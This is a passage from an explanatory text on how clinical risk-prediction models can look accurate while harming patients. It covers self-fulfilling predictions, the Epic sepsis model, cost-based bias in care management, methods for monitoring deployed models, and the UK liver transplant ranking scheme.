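The opposite happens when a prediction leads staff to do less. Suppose an intensive care score classifies 100 of 1,000 patients as hopeless. With full treatment, 80 of the 100 would die, along with 90 of the other 900. The hospital withdraws life support from the 100, and 98 of them die. Using the score has led to 18 more deaths, but its AUC has risen from 0.72 to 0.76. A reviewer who compared the predicted 80% with the recorded 98% might conclude that the score had underestimated these patients' risk of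 death.

Even if the score had picked the 100 patients at random, nearly all of them would have died without life support, and the score would have looked accurate in the records.

A prediction can also fulfil itself without changing the patient's condition, if the predicted outcome depends on a staff decision. Epic's deterioration index predicts calls to the rapid response team, among other events. If an alert brings the team to the bedside and the hospital logs the visit as a call, the alert counts as correct even if the patient was fine. Feng and colleagues note a similar problem with readmission models, because a hospital may be more likely to readmit someone from the emergency department if it has already labelled them high-risk.

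Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model keeps good discrimination. Their main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

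Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and that the centre used to give them all radiotherapy. After six months, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones were alive. Radiotherapy made no difference to survival for the slow tumours, but it had kept alive 20 of the patients with fast ones. Under the new rule, 60 patients with slow tumours and 20 with fast ones survive. Total survivors fall from 100 to 80, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

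The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid treating patients whose outlook is poor.

Their formal result covers a simple case. Before the model, doctors either treat everyone or treat no one. The model then uses one yes-or-no fact about the patient, such as fast or slow growth, to decide who gets treatment. Whether a change in AUC means benefit or harm depends on what doctors did before and on whom they treat now:

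| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The 1,000 ward patients belong in the top row, where a falling AUC means benefit, and the radiotherapy patients belong in the bottom row, where a rising AUC means harm. The second row describes a hospital that used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients. If the treatment was also helping low-risk patients, they do worse without it, which narrows the gap between the groups and lowers the AUC. These effects don't depend on how well the model ranked patients before its launch, so a high AUC in outside tests doesn't rule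 out harm.

When van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect, they found harmful models with a rising AUC at quite ordinary values. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. A hospital could seldom apply the table directly, however, because the researchers assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that all patients received the same care before the model was introduced. On most wards, doctors were already treating some patients and not others, a case the researchers leave to future work.

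They also prove that if a model was well calibrated on past records and stays so once staff use it to decide on treatment, then using it has made no difference to outcomes. In the first example, the model predicted a 40% risk of death for the flagged patients. If 40% of them still die after the alerts go live, the alerts are not helping them. In practice, a model could stay calibrated by coincidence, for instance if the alerts saved lives while incoming patients were getting sicker. Even so, a hospital whose alert model stays perfectly calibrated year after year should ask whether anyone is acting on the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such software concentrates on predictive performance, the measure these results call into question.

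### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The company had developed it using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hospitals that bought the model received an information sheet listing an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of them began using it.

The first large independent test of the model came from the University of Michigan in 2021 and covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold used in the test, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group for whom an alert could have made the clearest difference.

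Most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from their different definitions of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh, who led the evaluation, did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but objected that a model built this way learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them, and that clinicians miss some cases. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

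Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUC would have stayed the same.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured how much the timing of the scores mattered. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers excluded scores that came after staff had begun to act. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay.

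Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, which helps explain the difference. If the score jumped after a doctor gave antibiotics but before the patient met the formal criteria, it counted as an early warning. A hospital could review thousands of such cases and find the score very accurate, even though the warnings came after treatment had begun.

Results elsewhere were no better overall. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions.

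Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Epic also let each health system train the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same encounters in four health systems. Version 2 was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2, but more than 100 still had version 1.

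The new definition can also mislead because it depends partly on what staff do. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, and the patient's organs are failing. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 went live, which suggests that any such effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, so a case that both the staff and the model missed would not count as a miss. At Michigan, the study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of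 arriving, before the blood count that the model needs.

In the silent test by Dutta and colleagues, staff never saw the scores, so alerts could not change the label. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 under the consensus definition, and about the same when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test, so doctors' suspicions may still account for part of the model's performance.

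A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. A patient who stays two weeks gets more than a thousand scores, and many studies keep only the highest, while a nurse looking at a screen sees the current one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that version 2 of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately.

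None of these AUCs shows whether the alerts helped anyone. A randomised trial of version 1 in the emergency department at MetroHealth, in Ohio, tested this by pairing a sepsis flag with a message to a pharmacist. Patients got antibiotics sooner, and MetroHealth reported that they also spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care. A model with an unimpressive record elsewhere seems to have been useful in a department where somebody acted on it quickly. Nobody could have predicted this from the published AUCs, or known from the AUC of 0.87 at Michigan that many of the alerts there were late.

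### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Besides performativity, a good match with the records can mislead because the recorded target was the wrong one from the start.

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. Places are limited, so the systems use a score to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had unusually good access to the model's inputs, its scores and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked primary care doctors about anyone in the top 45%.

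The model predicted each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, because sick people cost more and every insurer already has the data. The model did not use race as an input, and the researchers found that its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

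The researchers found that, among patients whose scores were at the cutoff for automatic consideration, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Their blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results were also worse, so the difference was not just in how many diagnoses had been recorded.

Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this to barriers such as transport, time off work and distrust of doctors, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Patients who couldn't get to appointments cost little, so the model gave them low scores even though they might have needed the programme more than most.

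To measure the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically considered rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same inputs with different targets, so any difference in results came from the choice of target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

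The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the pattern in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Changing the model's target to combine health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes plans to use the combined target in a future version. That October, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked the company either to show that the score did not discriminate or to stop using it.

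Changing the target helped a lot but could not have removed the whole problem, because a chronic condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. To find the error, someone had to think of comparing recorded costs with a second measure of health. Better statistics on the costs alone would not have revealed it.

### Monitoring only the patients whom staff left alone

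A hospital needs a better measurement to correct a wrong target, but to account for the alerts' own effect on outcomes (performativity), it has to estimate what would have happened without them. Statisticians have proposed several ways to make this estimate, which differ mainly in what the hospital has to assume.

The simplest way to check the predictions is to ignore treated patients. If some flagged patients received no extra care, their outcomes show what happens without it, and the hospital can compare those outcomes with the predictions. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that this can work under either of two assumptions, as long as the hospital compares patients who have the same score.

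Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat may have nothing to do with how they would have fared untreated. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of dying without treatment, and staff treat 60 of them. If staff choose more or less at random, perhaps because the team is busy on some shifts, about 16 of the 40 untreated patients will die, which matches the 40% the model predicted.

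Doctors seldom choose at random which patients to treat. If they treat the 60 of 100 flagged patients who look sickest, the remaining 40 might have a risk of only 25%, and the model would appear to overestimate the risk. Instead of assuming random choice, a hospital can assume that the gap between the untreated patients' risk and the risk of all flagged patients stays constant. If the death rate among its untreated flagged patients has always been 25% and is now 35%, it can then conclude that the underlying risk has risen by ten percentage points, even though it doesn't know the true level.

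This assumption fails if doctors start to trust the model more. Suppose they begin treating the 80 sickest flagged patients, and the 20 they leave untreated have a 15% risk. The death rate among the untreated falls from 25% to 15%, and the hospital might conclude that the model had gone wrong when only the doctors' decisions had changed. Feng and colleagues expect trust to vary in this way. Staff who used the sepsis system TREWS were more or less likely to respond to it depending on their earlier experience with it.

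Overall accuracy is harder to recover than accuracy at a given score, because the untreated patients are mostly low-risk. In the first example, suppose staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients and 100 of the 900 unflagged, choosing within each group without regard to prognosis. Among untreated patients, 8 of 20 flagged and 40 of 800 unflagged will die. The model flagged 17% of these deaths, but it would have flagged 47% of all deaths if no one had been treated.

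### Reweighting and adding back prevented deaths

Reweighting can correct that figure by letting each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who got treatment. One in five flagged patients went untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts as five people, and the group's 8 deaths become 40. Eight in nine unflagged patients went untreated, so each of those counts as 1.125 people, and their 40 deaths become 45. The total is 85 deaths, 47% of them among flagged patients, as in the silent run.

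Reweighting has two main requirements. First, the hospital must have recorded everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the patient's chances, including whatever made a nurse uneasy, and it cannot check that it has done so. Second, every kind of patient must have had some chance of going untreated. If staff treated 98 of 100 flagged patients, each of the other two would count as 50. The estimated number of deaths without treatment would then be 0, 50 or 100, depending on whether neither, one or both of them died. Doctors who trust a good model will treat nearly everyone it flags, so reweighting gets less reliable as the model gets more useful. The hospital also needs a period after the launch to learn how likely staff are to treat each kind of patient, and that knowledge goes out of date when their habits change.

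Ansari and colleagues avoid relying on the few untreated patients. They estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back:

change in event rate = (effect of treatment × share treated) after launch − (effect of treatment × share treated) before launch

In the 1,000-patient example, nobody received the extra care before the launch. Afterwards 100 patients did, and it lowered their risk of death by 20 percentage points. The overall death rate therefore changed by −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02, or 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Adding these 20 deaths to the 65 recorded gives 85. Adding them to the 20 deaths among the 100 flagged patients gives 40, which matches the original 40% risk.

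The arithmetic is easy, but the hospital has to know that care lowered risk by 20 points. If it believed the reduction was only 10 points, it would estimate the flagged patients' untreated risk at 30% and wrongly conclude that the model overestimated risk. A trial of the treatment would be the best source for this number. Without one, the hospital has to estimate it from records, which again requires assuming that they include everything relevant. Ansari and colleagues recovered the true accuracy in simulations, where they knew it. Their method so far handles one prediction per patient and a yes-or-no outcome, so it would not directly fit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

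Adding an input for whether staff treated the patient is a poor way to correct for the effect of treatment on outcomes. Because doctors treat the sickest patients, the model tends to learn that treatment raises the risk. It would then predict an even higher risk for the patients whom treatment had just saved.

### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by using a hold-out group, a few randomly chosen patients for whom the software still calculates scores but withholds alerts. Their outcomes show how accurate the model still is when its alerts don't affect care. Comparing patients whose alerts were withheld with patients whose alerts were sent shows whether the alerts help.

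Withholding alerts to create a hold-out group raises an ethical problem. If the hospital in the example withheld one alert in ten, it would need about 10,000 patients to get a hold-out group of 100 flagged patients. About 40 of them would die, compared with 20 if staff had received the alerts. Before the launch, nobody knows whether the alerts work, and withholding them is no worse than usual care. Once staff rely on the alerts, Ansari and colleagues argue, a missing one may put a patient at risk because nurses may assume that all is well. In a silent run before the launch, every patient is in effect in the hold-out group, and staff do not yet depend on the alerts. But a silent run provides little evidence of the model's accuracy three years later.

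Withholding alerts for individual patients can also make the model's benefit look smaller than it is. A doctor who has seen many sepsis alerts may get better at spotting sepsis and treat patients without alerts sooner too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns clinicians or wards to have the model or not.

A more drastic option is to randomise the care itself. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this for a readmission model, with patients randomly assigned to be discharged with or without a follow-up appointment within five days. They expected randomised data to reveal faults in the model sooner, and it did when the fault concerned patients who got the appointment. Ordinary records revealed faults sooner for patients who did not get one, because those records included more such patients. A check that ignored performativity,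 the model's influence on the outcomes it predicts, was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest.

Randomisation also does not establish exactly what the hospital has tested. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate three steps between a model and a patient: a clinician considers the recommendation, decides whether to follow it, and then the treatment does or does not happen. Staff at two hospitals might each follow 80% of alerts. If one group overrides alerts for patients who are already dying and the other overrides them for the patients who could most easily be saved, the same model will have very different results. A log showing that an alert appeared on screen does not prove that anyone read it, and the doctor may have already planned a treatment that matches the recommendation.

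The way software presents a prediction can also affect patient outcomes. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of a model that predicts nausea after surgery, which had very different results. One was a cluster-randomised trial of software that helped anaesthetists make their own decision, and the other was a before-and-after comparison of software that told them what to do. Because both the study design and the software differed, the studies do not show which caused the difference in results.

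### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A hospital that will not randomise can compare patients just above its alert threshold with patients just below it, as the Stanford study of Epic's deterioration index did. This method, called regression discontinuity, is valid only if the underlying risk changes smoothly across the threshold and the alert is the only thing that changes abruptly there. The first assumption could fail if a worried nurse repeats a measurement until the score crosses the threshold, because the patients just above it would then be sicker than those just below. The second could fail if another programme uses the same cutoff.

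Hospitals also change their thresholds and update their models, which standard versions of the method do not allow for. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) give the example of a heart-disease prevention programme with room for 30% of patients. The programme first refers everyone with a risk above 10%, but this is too many people, so it gradually raises the threshold to about 18%. A patient with a 15% risk would have been referred early on but not later, so the records cover patients treated under different rules. The hospital also uses earlier patients' data to set each new threshold, so one patient's care can affect another's.

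Their solution is to calculate each patient's score under every version of the model and threshold, then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar. In a simulation of the prevention programme, the true effect of referral was to raise attendance by 24.7 percentage points for patients at the final threshold, and the method estimated 24.0. A hospital can do this only if it can still run the old versions on new patients, which requires an archived copy of each version or a vendor willing to keep them.

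## How good average results can hide harm to some patients

Hold-out groups, randomised trials and threshold comparisons all estimate an average effect. If a hospital finds that an alert lowers the death rate from 15% to 10%, the alert has prevented more deaths than it caused, but it may still have caused some. An alert can distract a doctor from a more urgent problem, and a treatment that helps most flagged patients can harm a few.

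### Chance, risk and individual variation

Chance is one of three reasons why patients who get the same alert can fare differently. Of nine women who each have an 11% risk of a bleed after a fall, about one will bleed, and nothing in their records explains why she bled and the others didn't. Her bleed doesn't show that the model or the doctor made a mistake.

Patients also differ in risk. Suppose extra care halves everyone's risk of dying from an infection but adds a 3-point risk of a fatal complication. It would lower one patient's risk of death from 40% to 23% but raise another's from 4% to 5%. The care works equally well against both infections, but only the higher-risk patient should get it. A risk score distinguishes these two patients, so a well-chosen threshold would give the care only to the patient it helps.

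Individual variation is harder to deal with. The same decision can affect patients differently, even when they have the same risk score. Two patients might each have a 20% risk of dying and trigger the same sepsis alert, so staff give both antibiotics and a lot of intravenous fluid. One has an infection and recovers, but the other has heart failure, and the fluid collects in her lungs. No threshold can separate them, because their scores are identical.

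If the woman with heart failure dies, nobody can tell from her record whether the alert caused her death, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. With a lasting condition such as high blood pressure, a doctor can start a drug, stop it and compare the readings, but this isn't possible when the outcome is death.

### How many patients an alert could be killing

A trial cannot identify the patients an alert kills, but it does limit how many there can be. Every patient belongs to one of four groups: those who would die with or without the alert, those it would save, those it would kill, and those who would survive either way. The trial measures two death rates, each of which combines two of these groups:

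- Without the alert: die either way + saved = 15%
- With the alert: die either way + killed = 10%

Subtracting one line from the other gives saved − killed = 5%. Everyone the alert kills is among the 10% who die with it, so the share killed lies between 0 and 10%. The share saved is always five points higher, so it lies between 5% and 15%. Here are three of the possibilities for 1,000 patients:

| | No one killed | In between | Most killed |
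|---|---|---|---|
| Would die either way | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Saved by the alert | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Killed by the alert | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Would survive either way | 850 | 800 | 750 |

Every column has 150 deaths without the alert and 100 with it. A trial of a million patients would measure the two death rates more precisely but could not show which column was correct.

If the death rate is p₁ with the alert and p₀ without it, the alert kills at least p₁ − p₀ of patients (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. The range is narrow when deaths are rare. In the CONCERN trial, 0.55% of patients in units with the warning system died, so the system killed at most that share of them, taking the rate as exact.

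Results for separate groups of patients can also narrow the range. Suppose half the patients in the 15% and 10% example are on a surgical ward, where the alert cuts the death rate from 20% to 5%, and half are on a medical ward, where it raises the rate from 10% to 15%. The alert must then be killing at least 5% of the medical patients, which raises the lower limit for all patients from zero to 2.5%. The upper limit is still 10%.

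If the hospital cannot tell in advance whom the alert would harm, its best choice is to leave the alert on for everyone, since the alert reduces deaths by 50 in every column. If the right-hand column were true and the hospital could identify the patients the alert would harm, it could prevent another 100 deaths by switching the alert off for them. The search for such patients usually starts with subgroups.

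### Kidney-injury alerts in six hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The results at some hospitals differed from the overall result. The condition affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. The alert used a fixed rule about rising creatinine, not a learned model, but it reached staff much as a learned model's warnings do.

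Between March 2018 and December 2019, the record system at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island randomly assigned 6,030 adults with kidney injury to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the patient's chart. It had an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of tests. In the usual-care group, the software logged a silent alert. The review boards did not require patients' consent, partly because they considered the alert unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

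Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen. Staff had evidently noticed the alerts, because they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of the alert group within a day, compared with 34.8% of the other patients. The same share of each group died, but the hospitals differed:

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care |
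|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more patients in the alert group died than would have at the usual-care rate, and at the teaching hospitals about 27 fewer did, so the differences cancel out in the bottom row. The fall at the teaching hospitals could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 0.74 to 1.06. At the non-teaching hospitals, the interval ran from 1.22 to 2.72.

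The bounds on how many patients the alert killed or saved also change when the non-teaching hospitals are considered separately. With a death rate of 8.9% in both groups, the alert might have killed no one. If the rates at the non-teaching hospitals are taken at face value, it killed between 7.0% and 15.6% of the patients there who had it, and saved between 0 and 8.6%. An outside safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but its analyses did not separate the hospitals.

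### Whether to believe the result from two hospitals

Testing many subgroups often produces false positives. Wilson and colleagues also compared 18 subgroups, chosen in advance, by age, sex, race, kidney function, type of admission and intensive care. If an alert had no effect on anyone and the subgroups were independent, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The alert's effect was broadly similar across all 18.

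The hospital result is more credible than a stray finding from such a list. Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alerts began at the sites where the harm later appeared. The usual-care death rate of 8.6% matched the rate at the non-teaching hospitals two years before the trial, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the excess risk.

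However, the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, and another division might have looked just as meaningful. If the alert had the same effect on deaths everywhere, a difference at least this large between teaching and non-teaching hospitals would occur in about one in 1,000 trials (P = 0.001). Multiplying by 31 for the possible divisions, a crude and cautious correction, gives 0.03. Multiplying again by four, for the combined outcome and its three parts, gives 0.12. The finding is therefore worth taking seriously but well short of proof.

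The researchers also did not find out how the alert could have killed anyone. They suspected that the extra fluids had overloaded patients' hearts and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. Medicines, kidney consultations, the seniority of the staff who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain them either.

The best test of a subgroup finding is another trial, and subgroup findings about kidney alerts have held up poorly. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial of 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania that found no overall benefit, and later modelling of the trial's data that picked out older patients, women and people with lower baseline creatinine as those who might benefit most. In the 2021 trial, none of these characteristics made much difference. The groups showing signs of harm also differed between the trials. *Automated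 Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that the earlier trial had found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury but not with fewer deaths. Wilson later tested a narrower alert, for patients taking drugs that could damage their kidneys further. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup had better outcomes. This is another subgroup finding that needs a second trial.

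Wilson and colleagues say it is too early to blame the harm on the hospitals' non-teaching status, but they still argue against using alerts that only inform staff of the diagnosis. That seems right, because their alert had no proven benefit to set against a possible harm, so a hospital would lose little by switching it off. If the alert had clearly saved lives overall, a hospital would need stronger evidence of harm before withdrawing it from some patients. That evidence would take a long time to collect, since only 13% of the trial's patients were at the two non-teaching hospitals.

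### How uncertain one patient's risk score is

A subgroup result is an average over hundreds of people. A risk score also describes a group, the patients with similar recorded facts, although it looks more personal. Calibration only requires the group's average to be right. If 3% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 3% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which patients are more likely to develop it.

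A calibrated score may leave out a lot about a patient's risk, as an example from the head-injury model shows. The model gives the woman who fell on the stairs an 11% risk of an injury inside the skull. If she also took a coumarin blood thinner, it would give her 23%. Suppose a quarter of the women like her take one, and a second model has no input for it. The second model could give all of them a 14% risk and be perfectly calibrated, although the fuller model would give none of them 14%. The fuller model leaves things out too, so its 11% is also an average over people who differ in ways it does not record.

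The estimate is also less certain when the records contain few similar patients. If 40 past patients closely resembled her and 4 of them had a bleed, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 23%. If the threshold for scanning is 10%, her true risk could plausibly be on either side of it. A regression can narrow the interval by also using data from patients who resemble her less, but only if its formula is right for her. In the pneumonia project, five models with similar error rates made most of their errors on different patients.

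Sometimes the records contain no evidence about which prediction suits a new patient. In 2018 the UK began ranking people waiting for a liver transplant by how long statistical models predicted they would survive. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that allocates organs, lists the models' weights. The model for waiting patients without cancer had a separate weight for each year in which patients had joined the list, from 2006 to 2012. People who joined in 2009 died or became too ill for a transplant at 0.21 times the rate of similar people who joined in 2006.

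The model had no weight for patients who joined after 2012, so the statisticians treated them as if they had joined in 2006. A patient with a 50% chance of surviving a given period if treated as a 2006 patient would have had an 86% chance if treated as a 2009 patient (74% to 93%, based on the confidence interval for the 2009 weight). The statisticians could not use calibration on the old records to decide which year to use, because the choice changed the predictions only for new patients.

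### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the recipient according to need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking of patients for most livers from brain-dead donors. Centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Emergencies and some rarer conditions have separate routes.

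When a liver becomes available, the software makes two predictions for each compatible patient, using 28 facts about the patient and the donor:

1. How many days of the next five years the patient would survive without a transplant
2. How many days they would survive with this liver

The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient's team declines, the offer moves down the list.

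Survival without a transplant is harder to predict, because most people on the list get a transplant and few are still waiting after two years. The sickest patients also tended to get livers soonest, so dropping them from the data at transplant would have made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians reweighted the data to correct for this, but the corrected estimates had wide confidence intervals.

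Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplant did not get worse, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who helped develop the scheme. Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill within a year of joining the list has varied between 6% and 12% since the launch, compared with 10% to 11% in the years before.

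These are before-and-after comparisons, and the scheme changed other things besides the scoring. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest that national sharing may have helped by reaching very sick patients in regions where livers had been scarce.

### The five-year limit and younger patients

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned the scheme's planners that capping survival at five years "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The planners had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Five-year survival, like cost in the US care-management score, was a convenient target that differed from what people cared about.

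Researchers measured the effect in 2024, using records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit together with representative synthetic data. The older and younger patients were equally ill according to UKELD, the blood-test score that the UK uses for the severity of liver disease. Their Transplant Benefit Scores were very different:

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
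|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is about 1,600 days for both groups, because predictions are capped at five years (about 1,826 days) and most recipients live that long. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on predicted survival without a transplant.

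Suppose a new liver would give a 35-year-old another 30 years of life and a 65-year-old another 12. Without one, the younger patient would survive for 861 days and the older one for 263. The transplant would therefore add about 27.6 years for the younger patient and 11.3 for the older one. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains at most 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient gets the liver.

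The same researchers found that some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum severity for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Narayanan and colleagues quote Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That was too strong as a description of who received livers, because 51% of the patients aged 17 to 29 in one NHS analysis had a transplant in the scheme's first full financial year, compared with 55% of those in their sixties. Some of the younger patients may have received livers that teams had declined for people ranked above them.

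There is a case for giving older patients priority. If the predictions are right, a 65-year-old is in more immediate danger than a 35-year-old with the same blood results. Death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups after the scheme began, which suggests that it corrected an earlier disadvantage for older people. But the researchers caution that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could have made the predictions inaccurate. Even with accurate predictions, the NHS would still have to decide whether to try to prevent the most deaths in the next five years or gain the most years of life.

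Death counts also leave out the effects of waiting on patients who survive. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, accepts that fewer people had died waiting but points out that some groups wait much longer than others. A hospital that tracked only deaths would count a patient as a success even if, like one quoted in the review, they had waited over three years and become too ill to work.

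### Why the weights did not reveal the cancer problem

The scheme also gave low priority to patients with liver cancer, whose tumours can grow or spread while they wait. Narayanan and colleagues report that the score rarely directed livers to these patients in its first three years. Critics writing in *The Lancet* in 2023 showed that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it.

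The weights were not hidden inside a neural network. The scheme used Cox regression, a standard method for survival times, and its weights fit on a few pages. But no weight for cancer appeared anywhere. The statisticians had fitted one pair of models to patients with cancer and another pair to everyone else, so each list of weights only compared patients within the same group. How the groups compared with each other depended mainly on the baseline, a survival curve for a reference patient in each group:

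predicted survival = baseline survival^(e^sum)

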